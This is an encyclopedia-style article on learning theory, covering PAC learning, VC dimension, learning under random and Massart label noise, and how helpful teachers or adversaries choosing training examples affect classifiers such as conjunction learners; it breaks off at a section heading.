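# Learning classifiers from random, helpful and adversarial training data

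## The standard model of learning and who chooses the examples

A classifier is a rule that assigns one of two labels to an input, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or abnormal or healthy for a medical scan. In supervised learning, a program called the learner derives this rule from labeled examples. Learning theory, a field shared by computer science and statistics, studies how accurate the rule will be and how many examples the learner needs. Both depend on where the examples came from. Most of the theory assumes that they are drawn at random, as when a hospital collects scans of whichever patients walk in. Other parts consider a teacher who picks instructive examples or an adversary who picks misleading ones. Adversaries are a practical concern for spam filters and other security software, because the people the software is meant to stop write much of the material it learns from.

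### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set out the framework that most of this theory still uses. In today's terms, an example is a description of an object, usually a list of its features, and its label is positive or negative. The target is the true rule that assigns the correct label to every example. The learner does not know the target, but it knows a hypothesis class, the set of rules it will consider. The usual assumption is that the target is in this class, which Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, call the realizable setting. Without this assumption, the setting is "agnostic", and the learner aims only to come close to the best rule in the class.

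Examples come from an unknown probability distribution. The error of a rule is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new example from that distribution. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner given enough random examples must, with probability at least 1−δ, output a rule with error at most ε. This must hold for every target in the class and every distribution.

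Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives a reason for each of the definition's two tolerances. The definition allows a small error ε because two rules may differ only on some very rare case, so learning the target exactly could require seeing almost every possible example. The tolerance δ covers the chance that the learner draws an unrepresentative sample.

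The demanding requirement of success under every distribution is feasible because the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Kearns and Li point out in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that the learner may never see certain kinds of example in training because they are extremely rare, but they are just as rare in the test, so mistakes on them add almost nothing to its error rate. PAC theory gives no guarantee if the distribution changes after training. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

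### What the i.i.d. assumption provides

An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") sample consists of examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution, here the same one used for testing. Sharing a distribution makes the training data resemble the test data, and independence means that nobody chose any example with knowledge of the others. A short proof shows where each assumption is used.

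An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is a learner that outputs a rule from the class with the fewest disagreements with the training data. When every label is correct and the class contains the target, the fewest is zero, so an ERM may output any rule that fits all the examples. The danger is that a bad rule, one with error above ε, happens to fit them too. A single random example contradicts a given bad rule with probability above ε, and this step uses the shared distribution. The chance that n examples all fail to contradict it is at most (1−ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn), and this step uses independence, since it multiplies the n chances together. If the class holds M rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most M·e^(−εn). That falls to δ once

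n = (1/ε)(ln M + ln(1/δ)).

Servedio gives this bound for finite classes. The bound depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so a few thousand examples can be enough to choose among an astronomical number of rules.

Someone who chooses the examples with a particular bad rule in mind can pick ones that the rule labels correctly. The bad rule then fits the data even though every label is correct. The factor (1−ε)ⁿ no longer applies, because the examples were not drawn at random.

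Some proofs don't need full independence, only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Suppose the n training examples and the one test example are exchangeable. Then any of these n+1 examples could equally well have been the test example, so the learner's expected error equals the expected fraction of them that it gets wrong when each is withheld in turn and the learner trains on the other n.

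### VC dimension and the two standard rates

Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, which makes ln M infinite. The VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, takes its place. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane into a positive and a negative side, d is 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of some set of three points but cannot produce every labelling of any set of four. A class with large d can fit almost any labelling of a few examples, so a good fit to them is weak evidence that the rule is right.

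Two rates serve as benchmarks for n random examples with correct labels. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, state both for the expected error, up to constant factors:

- The best learners achieve d/n.
- Every ERM achieves (d/n)log(n/d).

No learner can improve on d/n across all distributions and targets. For some classes, an ERM can do no better than the second rate, including its logarithm. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the two expressions are 0.001 and about 0.007. They describe how error shrinks as data accumulate but are poor estimates of its actual size, because the textbook version of the ERM bound that Larsen and colleagues quote has a constant factor of 100, which would turn 0.007 into 0.7.

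The corresponding bounds that hold with probability 1−δ add a term log(1/δ)/n to each rate. Whether any learner could remove the logarithmic factor in n from these bounds was an open question from the late 1980s until *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) showed that one can. The learner in that proof trains on many overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote among the resulting rules. Its analysis depends more heavily on the randomness of the data than the ERM argument does, which becomes important once an adversary adds examples.

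### A conjunction learner

A conjunction is a rule that classifies an example as positive exactly when every feature in a certain set is present. Suppose the examples are messages and the features are short strings that a message may contain. The target conjunction requires k particular strings. All other strings are irrelevant, though they may well occur in positive messages.

The learner starts by requiring every feature. Each time it sees a positive example, it deletes the features that example lacks, because the target cannot require them. It keeps only the features that all positive examples so far share. Suppose the target is "contains A and B". If the first positive example contains A, B, C and E, the learner keeps those four. If the second contains A, B, D and E, the learner deletes C. It now requires A, B and E, and will keep requiring E until it sees a positive example without it.

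Valiant already learned rules by this kind of deletion. The method is an instance of the closure algorithm, which labels an example positive only if every rule consistent with the data does. It never deletes a feature that the target needs, so it never accepts a negative example. Its only mistakes are rejecting positives that lack an unneeded feature it has not yet deleted, such as E.

With 400 irrelevant features and k = 3 required ones, there are 2⁴⁰³ possible conjunctions. The formula for finite classes gives a sample size of about 5,700 random examples to reach an error of 5% with probability 99%. The VC dimension is 403, the number of features. Conjunctions can produce every labelling of a set of 403 messages that each lack a different single feature, because a conjunction labels a message negative exactly when it requires the feature that message lacks. They cannot produce every labelling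 of a larger set, because 2⁴⁰³ rules produce at most 2⁴⁰³ labellings.

Exchangeability gives a bound on this learner's expected error. Take n+1 random examples and withhold each in turn. The learner gets the withheld example wrong only if it is a positive that lacks some feature which all the other positives share. Each feature can cause at most one such error, because if two positives lack the feature, the learner always sees at least one of them and deletes the feature. With 400 irrelevant features, the learner can therefore get at most 400 of the n+1 withheld examples wrong, so its expected error is at most 400/(n+1), whatever the distribution. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proved that the closure algorithm attains the d/n rate, without the logarithm, on every "intersection-closed" class, meaning one where the examples that two rules both label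 positive are exactly the positives of some rule in the class. Conjunctions are intersection-closed because requiring the features of both rules gives another conjunction.

These bounds hold for the worst-case distribution, and a learner can need far fewer examples on a typical one. Suppose each of the 400 irrelevant features appears in a random positive example with probability 0.5, independently of the rest. An irrelevant feature survives 20 positives only if all 20 contain it, so the expected number of survivors is 400 × 0.5²⁰, or about 0.0004. The learner almost certainly ends with exactly the k features of the target.

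Now suppose someone arranges for each irrelevant feature to appear with probability 0.995. The expected number of irrelevant features left in the rule after 20 positives is 400 × 0.995²⁰, or about 362. The rule requires all of these features even though every label is correct and the learner has applied its algorithm correctly. A new positive from the same source contains all of them only about one time in six, so the rule rejects about five in six positives.

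This does not contradict PAC theory. The 20 positives are still independent draws from a fixed distribution, even though somebody chose it, and 20 examples are far too few to guarantee anything for a class with d = 403. The bound 400/(n+1) is then about 19, and a bound above 1 places no limit on a probability. More data from the same source would repair the rule, but slowly. The expected number of extra features left in the rule drops below one after 9 positives when each feature appears with probability 0.5, and after about 1,200 when the probability is 0.995. At probability 1, no amount of data would remove them. The resulting rule would be perfect by the theory's standard as long as the test positives also had those features, but the theory would guarantee nothing once they stopped having them.

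### Who picks the examples and who sets the labels

In Valiant's 1984 paper, the learner receives positive examples drawn from an arbitrary natural distribution and may also ask whether a given example is positive. Valiant did not want a teacher to have "the power to communicate a program instruction by instruction". A teacher who could choose the sequence of examples could use two of them as the 0 and 1 of a binary code and encode the answer. Drawing examples at random prevents this, and also prevents anyone from choosing a sequence to mislead the learner.

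Two questions separate the suppliers that later work has studied.

| Supplier | Who picks the examples? | Who sets the labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Nature, at random | The target |
| Nature with random classification noise | Nature, at random | The target, after which chance flips each label with probability η |
| Helpful teacher | The teacher, to speed learning | The target |
| Adversary with malicious noise | Nature, except that with probability η an adversary substitutes an example | The target on nature's examples, the adversary on the substitutes |
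| Adversary in a correctly labelled attack | The adversary, for all or some of the examples | The target |

The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples a teacher needs for the hardest target in it. Random classification noise, as Kearns and Li describe it, corrupts only labels and leaves the distribution of the examples unchanged. Malicious noise, by contrast, lets an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the target replace an example with anything.

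In a correctly labelled attack, the adversary chooses the examples but leaves their labels alone. Theory built for random label noise assumes that nature chooses the examples, and examines how much damage to the labels a learner can tolerate. Tolerating a high rate of flipped labels therefore doesn't protect a learner against an adversary who flips none. The 362 surviving features illustrate this, since all 20 examples are correctly labelled and a noise-tolerant method has no false labels to correct for.

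Newsome, Karp and Song observed in *Paragraph* (2006) that most machine learning algorithms were designed and evaluated for training data from an "indifferent entity", such as nature, or from a "helpful teacher". They noted that formal guarantees of fast learning also tend to assume that chance sets the features of each example or a teacher designs them to help. Filters for spam and for internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, instead learn from a malicious teacher, because the author of the spam or worm decides what the positive examples contain. The three authors called an adversary "delusive" if it supplies only correctly labelled examples but still sets out to mislead the learner, and they attacked learned worm filters, including a conjunction learner, in this way.

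## Random label noise and why it averages out

The guarantees for random examples described so far assume that every label is correct. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) asked what a learner can do when some labels are wrong by accident. They give the example of a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller and noting the result. Sometimes the officer misses a smuggler's contraband, or blames an ordinary traveller for contraband that someone else hid in the luggage. Such errors are modelled as random classification noise, where each label is flipped independently with probability η. This probability must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

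Even one wrong label can cause a learner to fail if it must fit all the data. Suppose the target is "contains A and B", and a negative message without B is wrongly labeled positive. The conjunction learner of the previous section deletes B and has no step for restoring it. More data makes the problem worse, since each additional mislabeled negative may remove another feature that the target needs.

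### Why the target still looks best

An ERM looks for the fewest disagreements and does not expect a perfect fit. Let e be a rule's error, measured against the correct labels. The rule disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the rule is wrong and the label is correct, which has probability e(1−η), or the rule is right and chance has flipped the label, which has probability (1−e)η. The sum is

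η + e(1−2η).

The target has error e = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. Every other rule disagrees with more, and the excess is proportional to its error. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that noise therefore leaves the ranking of the rules unchanged, even when the target is not in the class.

At η = 0.4, the target disagrees with 40% of the labels and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 42%. The gap comes entirely from the 10% of examples on which the two differ, since on the other 90% they give the same answer and so disagree with the same labels. On that 10%, the label matches the target six times in ten and the rule four times in ten, which gives the target a lead of 2 percentage points overall.

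A sample of 100 examples is too small to show this gap, because chance alone typically moves a rule's observed disagreement by about 5 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample size. It bounds the probability that a fraction observed in n independent examples is off by ξ or more, and the bound is 2e^(−2nξ²). If every rule's observed disagreement is within 1 point of its true value, the target stays below 41% and every rule with at least 10% error stays above it, so an ERM cannot choose a bad rule. For a class of M rules, it is enough that each one strays further than that with probability at most δ/M. Setting ξ = 0.01 and solving for n gives

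n = 5,000·ln(2M/δ).

For general ε and η, the 5,000 becomes 2/(ε²(1−2η)²). Learning the 403-feature conjunctions from the previous section would take about 1.4 million examples at δ = 0.01, compared with about 2,800 for the same accuracy with correct labels.

Much of that increase comes from the method of proof. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each rule's total disagreement, so the bound allows for noise on examples where the two rules agree, although that noise cannot affect which rule looks better. The comparison depends only on the examples where the rules differ, which number about εn. On those, the learner has to detect a majority of 1−η against η, which takes on the order of 1/(1−2η)² examples. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises a result of this kind by Laird. It shows that about d/(ε(1−2η)²) examples are enough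 for an ERM, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. Noise then multiplies the leading term of the sample size by 25 at η = 0.4 and by 2,500 at η = 0.49.

The learner does not need to know η in advance because it can estimate η from the lowest disagreement rate that any rule in the class has on the sample. This works because the target's disagreement rate is η and no rule has a lower one. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4 as an upper bound on η, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half and drawing a larger sample each time. It stops when some rule's disagreement rate on the sample is clearly below the current guess. If η is 0.4, 7/16 is the first guess that exceeds it.

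### Avoiding the search through every rule

These results show that the data contain enough information, but they do not provide a fast way to find the best rule. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the conjunction with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient method. Their proof encodes a graph as training data. Each vertex becomes a positive example that lacks one feature, and each edge becomes a negative example, repeated many times, that lacks two. The conjunction with the fewest disagreements rejects all the negative examples while requiring as few features as possible. Finding it is equivalent to finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

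They avoided this search by testing each string separately. If the target requires a string, every message that lacks it is truly negative, so a fraction η of those messages carry a positive label. If the target does not require the string, and a fraction q of the messages that lack it are truly positive, the fraction with a positive label is η + q(1−2η). At η = 0.4 and q = 0.25, that is 45% instead of 40%, and a large enough sample makes the difference detectable, so the method can tell which strings to drop. The resulting conjunction may not have the fewest disagreements with the sample, but with high probability its error is below ε. The method can also ignore strings that hardly any message lacks, since they barely affect the error as long as future messages come from the same distribution.

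### Learning from averages

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, generalized this approach. In his statistical query model, the learner submits a yes-or-no property of a labelled example, such as "lacks A and is positive", with a tolerance τ, and receives the probability of that property to within τ. An efficient learner may make only a moderate number of these queries, with tolerances that are not too small. The learner never sees an individual example, so one wrongly labelled message cannot mislead it into deleting a feature.

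With correct labels, a program can answer the queries by computing averages over a sample. With noisy labels, it must also undo the effect of the noise. The simplest case is a correlation, the average of g(x)·y, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and g(x) is a number computed from the example x. Each label is flipped with probability η, and a flip changes the sign of g(x)·y, so noise multiplies every correlation by (1−η) − η = 1−2η. At η = 0.4, a correlation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.06, and dividing by 0.2 restores it.

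Kearns extended this to any yes-or-no query by separating the examples for which the label affects the answer from those for which it does not. Aslam and Decatur (1994), in *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries*, found a simpler formula. Compute the average on the noisy data and call it P₁. Reverse every noisy label, compute the average again and call it P₂. The average for correct labels is

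((1−η)P₁ − ηP₂)/(1−2η).

Suppose the target requires A and half of all messages lack it. The true probability that a message lacks A and is positive is then 0. At a noise rate of η = 0.4, the noisy labels give P₁ = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the reversed labels give P₂ = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The formula gives (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3)/0.2 = 0.

Dividing by 1−2η also magnifies sampling error, by a factor of 5 in this example, so the learner needs about 25 times as many examples to reach the same tolerance. If η is unknown, Kearns runs the learner once for each of many guesses at η and keeps the resulting rule that agrees best with a large noisy sample. Aslam and Decatur reduced the number of guesses needed.

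Any efficient statistical query learner therefore becomes an efficient learner under random classification noise, at any rate below one half. Kearns found that nearly every class then known to be efficiently learnable from correct labels had such a learner. His list includes:

- conjunctions, including a version for few relevant features whose sample size grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features
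- decision lists, which are sequences of if-then tests
- rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, in any number of dimensions
- linear separators through the origin, when the examples are spread evenly in all directions

Existing algorithms often needed changes to tolerate label noise. The usual learner for rectangles draws the smallest box around all the positive examples, so one distant negative example mislabeled as positive can stretch the box across the whole space. Kearns's version divides each axis into intervals, estimates how common positives are in each, and places the edges of the box where positives first become common.

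The recipe has limits even for purely random noise. *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classifiers with more than two labels, where each label may randomly change to any other at known rates. Efficient algorithms achieve the optimal error with two labels, but the paper proves that with more labels, a statistical query learner needs resources that grow faster than any polynomial to do so.

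### Parity functions

Parity is the standard exception among two-label classes. A parity function has a hidden set of features and labels an example positive exactly when an odd number of them are present. With correct labels it is easy to learn, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds a solution. The solution must satisfy every equation, so one wrong label can make it wrong. With 100 features and 10% noise, a set of 100 examples has all its labels correct only about once in 38,000 attempts. That probability halves with roughly every seven additional features, so trying new sets of examples soon becomes impractical.

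Averages do not help a learner find a hidden parity function. If all combinations of features are equally likely, any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of them. A rule that gets even one feature of the hidden set wrong is therefore no more accurate than guessing, so the learner has no partial success to build on. Kearns proved that for any fixed query about N features, the correct answer has a variance of at most 1/2^(N+2) across the possible parity functions. With 100 features, the standard deviation is below 10⁻¹⁵. Any query with a realistic tolerance could therefore receive the same answer for almost every parity function, and the learner would learn almost nothing about the target.

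This proof requires no unproven assumption about computing, but it applies only to learners that use statistical queries. The noisy data still contain enough information to learn the class, because it has 2^N members and the sample size an ERM needs depends on the logarithm of that number. However, no fast algorithm is known. In November 2026 Diochnos still described efficient learning of noisy parity as a central open problem. Most researchers believe the problem is hard, and several cryptographic schemes depend on that hardness.

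### What the argument assumes

The formula η + e(1−2η) assumes that labels are flipped independently, that every example has the same flip rate, and that noise changes only the labels.

The guarantee still holds for some kinds of noise that are not independent. Kearns considered an adversary who fixes a schedule of flip rates in advance, such as a burst of wrong labels while a machine malfunctions, as long as the average rate stays at or below η. The adversary does not know which examples will arrive during the burst, so the wrong labels still fall on random examples. Shuffling the data then makes the burst look like ordinary noise, and learning is no harder than it is with ordinary noise.

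An adversary who sees the examples before choosing which labels to flip is far more dangerous. The rule with 10% error disagrees with 10% of the correct labels, and the target with none. By flipping slightly more than half of the labels on which the two differ, or just over 5% of all labels, the adversary makes the wrong rule fit better than the target. Random flips cannot do this in a large sample even at a rate of 40%, because they hit fewer than half of those labels. Diochnos gives an example, using rules that depend only on how many features are present, in which the power to flip slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of the labels is enough to force every ERM to an error of at least ε. When an adversary may replace whole examples, the noise rate essentially sets a minimum error for every learner, as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious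 noise?*

The assumption that noise leaves the examples untouched matters even when every label is correct. Angluin and Laird warned that their results do not cover a faulty transmission line that also garbles the features, because the learner then sees examples from a different distribution. Dividing by 1−2η recovers the correct average only for the distribution that supplied the examples. In the previous section, somebody deliberately made each irrelevant feature appear in 99.5% of positive messages. The probability that a message is positive and lacks a given irrelevant feature is then at most 0.005, compared with 0 for a required feature. This difference is smaller than a query tolerance of 0.01, so the answers give the learner no evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

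### Massart noise

Real labelling errors seldom occur at a single rate, because people make more mistakes on ambiguous cases than on clear ones. Massart noise, named after the statistician Pascal Massart, allows each example x its own flip rate η(x), as long as none exceeds a limit η below one half. An adversary may set these rates. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent version in which the adversary controls a randomly chosen fraction η of the labels. Random classification noise at rate η would flip all of these labels, so the adversary can only remove errors by leaving some of them correct.

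The limit on the noise rate must hold for every example, not just on average. Angluin and Laird showed this with two types of example, recast here as two types of traveller, all of them smugglers. Type a makes up 10% of the travellers, and the officer mislabels it 60% of the time. Type b makes up the other 90%, and the officer mislabels it 48% of the time. The target rule, which calls every traveller a smuggler, therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls only type b smugglers disagrees with 47.2%, so it looks better than the target. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) draws the same contrast with adversarial noise, which can concentrate on rare examples because nothing limits its rate at each point.

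With the limit in place, the target still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels. Wherever a rule differs from the target, its expected disagreement is higher by 1−2η(x), which is at least 1−2η. Under a limit of 0.4, a rule with 10% error therefore has an expected disagreement at least 2 percentage points above the target's, as before, and the gap is larger if the adversary leaves labels alone where the two differ. For a finite class of M rules, *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) gives a bound of about ln(M/δ)/(n(1−2η)) on how far the learned rule's disagreement exceeds the target's after n examples.

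Reducing the noise on some examples can break a fast algorithm. Kearns's correction divides the noisy correlation by one known number, but under Massart noise each example has its own factor 1−2η(x), where η(x) is its flip rate, and the learner does not know these factors. Suppose g(x)·y is +1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half, so the true correlation is 0. An adversary keeps the flip rate at 0.4 on the first half and removes all noise from the second. The noisy correlation is then 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.4. Dividing by 0.2 gives −2, which is impossible because the correlation must lie between −1 and 1.

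Most work on this difficulty concerns halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Researchers usually measure error against the noisy labels, so even the target has an error equal to the average flip rate. A learner with unlimited computing time can come within ε of that. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) reports that no efficient algorithm had a non-trivial guarantee until 2019, when one reached η + ε, and that there is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better in general. If 5% of examples have a flip rate of 0.4 and the rest have none, the target disagrees with 2% of labels, but the efficient algorithm guarantees only that the error is at most about 40%.

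Diakonikolas and Zarifis and, independently, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed to reach error η + ε. Both assume a margin γ, meaning that all examples have length at most 1 and none lies closer than γ to the target's boundary. Earlier efficient algorithms needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³) examples, and the new ones need about 1/(γ²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. With γ = ε = 0.1, the number falls from about 10 million to about 10,000, though a learner with unlimited time would need only about 1,000. The new bound matches that of the best efficient algorithms known for random classification noise. The standard training objective for this problem weights each mistake by its distance from the current boundary, so distant examples can dominate. The new algorithms roughly divide out that distance, which brings the objective closer to counting mistakes.

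Efficient learners can do better than η + ε if the examples follow a known distribution. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) presents an algorithm for Gaussian data, which form a bell curve in every direction. The algorithm first tests the sample and, if the sample passes, returns a halfspace with close to the lowest possible error. The number of examples it uses is the number of features raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so it takes more than polynomial time.

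Other work assumes Tsybakov noise, which lets the flip rate approach one half as long as examples with such high rates are rare. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, established the best achievable error for general classes. Their learner achieves it by dividing the examples into regions of roughly similar noise and limiting the errors in each region separately.

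Uniform noise is not always the easiest kind for an efficient learner, as Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026) show in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*. They study Gaussian data in which one label is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 examples are truly negative and 10% of all labels are flipped at random. About 90 negatives keep their label and about 990 positives become false negatives, so about 92% of the examples labelled negative are mislabelled. These false negatives come from all over the positive region, so they give almost no information about where the boundary lies. If errors instead become rarer with distance from the boundary, most false negatives lie near it, and the average position of the examples labelled negative still indicates the boundary's direction. With N features and a rare label of probability close to ε, a learner can use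 this average to find a good rule from about N/ε examples when N is large, even if labels at the boundary are nearly random. The best efficient algorithm known for uniform noise needs about N/ε² examples.

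## How a helpful teacher reduces the number of examples

So far the examples have been drawn at random, and the learner has had to wait for informative ones. A teacher who knows the target can choose those examples directly. Shinohara and Miyano, in *Teachability in Computational Learning* (1991), and Goldman and Kearns, in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995), asked how few examples such a teacher needs.

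A teaching set for a target rule is a set of correctly labelled examples that no other rule in the class fits. The teaching dimension of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the target that needs the most examples. This definition assumes a cautious learner, which chooses a rule only when the examples have ruled out all the others.

### Thresholds, conjunctions and single points

A threshold on a line is a rule that labels a number positive when it is at least θ. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) starts with the whole numbers from 1 to 10. To teach "9 and above", the teacher shows 8 as a negative and 9 as a positive, and no other threshold fits both. If θ can be any real number, no finite set of examples identifies it exactly, because infinitely many thresholds fit between any two points. But two examples placed ε apart, one on each side of θ,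 locate it to within ε.

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, compare how many examples a learner needs to locate a threshold to within 0.001 when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With random examples it needs about 1,000, because neighbouring points must be only about 0.001 apart. If the learner chooses its own points and asks for their labels, it needs about 10, since each answer halves the remaining interval. With a teacher it needs two, whatever the tolerance. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) explains why even a learner that asks good questions needs more examples than one with a teacher. The learner cannot know in advance which label it will receive, so each answer gives it at most one bit of information on average. This limit does not apply to the teacher, who already knows the answer.

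A teacher needs at most k+1 examples to identify a conjunction that requires k strings. Suppose the target is "contains A and B". The teacher first shows a positive message that contains only A and B, which rules out every conjunction that requires any other string. A negative message that contains only A then shows that B is necessary, and a negative message that contains only B shows that A is necessary. With k = 3 and 400 irrelevant strings, four examples identify the target exactly, whereas the formula for random examples gave about 5,700 for an error of 5%. The k+1 bound does not depend on the number of irrelevant strings. But the teaching dimension of the whole class is 403, the same as its VC dimension, because the hardest target requires all 403 strings and the teacher needs a separate negative example for each.

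Teaching can also take far more examples than random learning. Suppose at most one of 1,000 machines on a network is infected. Each rule in the class labels one machine positive, or none, so the class consists of all single points plus the empty set. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule labels two machines positive. If a machine is infected, the teacher only has to show that machine. If the network is clean, the teacher has to show all 1,000, since any machine left out could be the infected one. The teaching dimension is 1,000, and it grows with the network while the VC dimension stays at 1.

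A learner with random examples avoids this problem because PAC learning tolerates mistakes on rare cases. It can assume that the network is clean until it sees an infected machine. Its error exceeds 5% only if the infected machine has more than a 5% chance of being drawn each time, and 90 random draws would miss such a machine less than 1% of the time.

### Learners that expect a teacher

The cautious learner ignores what the teacher leaves out. If the network had an infected machine, a helpful teacher would have shown it, so a lesson without one suggests that the network is clean.

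Recursive teaching, which Zilles and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses this inference. Teacher and learner agree on an order for the rules, and the teaching set for each rule has to exclude only the rules after it. For the network, the 1,000 "infected" rules come first, and each needs one positive example. The "clean" rule comes last and needs no examples, because there are no rules left to exclude. The recursive teaching dimension, which is the size of the largest teaching set under the best order, is 1.

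Preference-based teaching describes a similar agreement from the learner's side. The learner ranks the rules and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the data. In this case, it picks "clean" unless it sees an infected machine. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes that the two models need the same number of examples for finite classes. The conjunction learner of the first section also uses a ranking. It picks the conjunction with the most requirements that fits the data, so one positive message containing only A and B teaches it the target without any negatives.

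Some agreements between teacher and learner amount to cheating. If they number all the rules and all the possible examples, the teacher can show example 17 to mean rule 17, whatever the example's label. As Zhu and colleagues point out, one example is then enough to teach any rule. Valiant also worried about a teacher encoding the answer. The usual safeguard, from Goldman and Mathias (1996), is that once the learner has settled on a rule, further examples that fit the rule must not make it switch to another. This rules out the numbering scheme, because an additional correct example would have a different number and so point to a different rule. The teacher and learner can still agree on a ranking of the rules, since the highest-ranked rule that fits the examples remains the learner's choice as long as it fits any new ones.

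In the non-clashing teaching of Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), the teacher may assign any correctly labelled examples to each rule, provided that no two rules each fit the other's teaching set. If two rules did, the safeguard would require a learner shown both sets to choose both rules, which it cannot do. According to *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026), non-clashing teaching needs the fewest examples of any model that respects the safeguard and has the teacher present all the examples at once.

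Mansouri and colleagues give a class of six rules on six points where the number of examples needed falls from three to two to one as the learner assumes more about the teacher:

| Rule | Points it labels positive | Examples for a cautious learner | Examples with the best ranking | Non-clashing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1, 6 | 2 | 2 | point 1 |
| R2 | 2, 6 | 2 | 2 | point 2 |
| R3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 | point 3 |
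| R4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | point 4 |
| R5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 2 | point 5 |
| R6 | 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 2 | point 6 |

A positive label on point 1 fits R1, R3, R4 and R5. The learner chooses R1, because the teacher would have shown a different point for any of the others. No single ranking could produce all the learner's choices, because the learner prefers R1 to R4 after seeing point 1, R4 to R6 after point 4, and R6 to R1 after point 6.

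### How the count relates to the VC dimension

In the network example, the agreement reduces the count from 1,000 to 1, which equals the VC dimension. Hu, Wu, Li and Wang proved in 2017 that the recursive teaching dimension of any class with VC dimension d is at most of order d². Nobody knows whether a bound proportional to d holds for every class. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) proves such a bound, 2d+2, for another family of classes. Each rule in this family splits the vertices of a graph into two sides so that no path without shortcuts leaves a side and returns to it.

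The recursive teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension, d. The smallest class where this happens, named after Manfred Warmuth, has ten rules on five points. Its VC dimension is 2 and its recursive teaching dimension is 3. Its non-clashing teaching dimension is 2, and researchers conjecture that this dimension never exceeds d. Liu and Li (2026) offered a proof for all finite classes in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, but the proof fails because it relies on the false claim that in every such class some labelling of d points belongs to exactly one rule. In Warmuth's class, every labelling of two points that occurs belongs to at least two rules.

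In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, Khazaliya and Kuske (October 2026) still described the question as open, but they settled it for one family of rules. Each rule in this family labels a vertex and its direct neighbours positive in a graph that can be drawn without crossing edges. Two examples are always enough, which improves on the upper bound of five from Bhore and colleagues. Deciding whether one example is enough is NP-hard even for this family.

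Allowing negative examples can greatly reduce the number of examples a teacher needs. *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025) cites the case of vertices arranged in a ring, where each rule labels as positive every vertex within some distance of a centre. Two examples are enough if the teacher can use negative ones, but with positive examples alone, no fixed number is enough for rings of every size.

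A related problem is sample compression, which means keeping a few examples from a sample and rebuilding the labels of all the rest from them. It resembles teaching when the teacher can only use examples from a given sample. The best general bound that did not depend on the sample's size was exponential in d until Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, reduced it to about d² log² d examples and a little side information. An AI system found the proof autonomously. Their method also picks the first rule in a fixed order that fits certain labels, but it works with any order. A recursive teacher can choose an order that suits the class and use examples from outside the sample.

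### What the agreement costs when the teacher is an adversary

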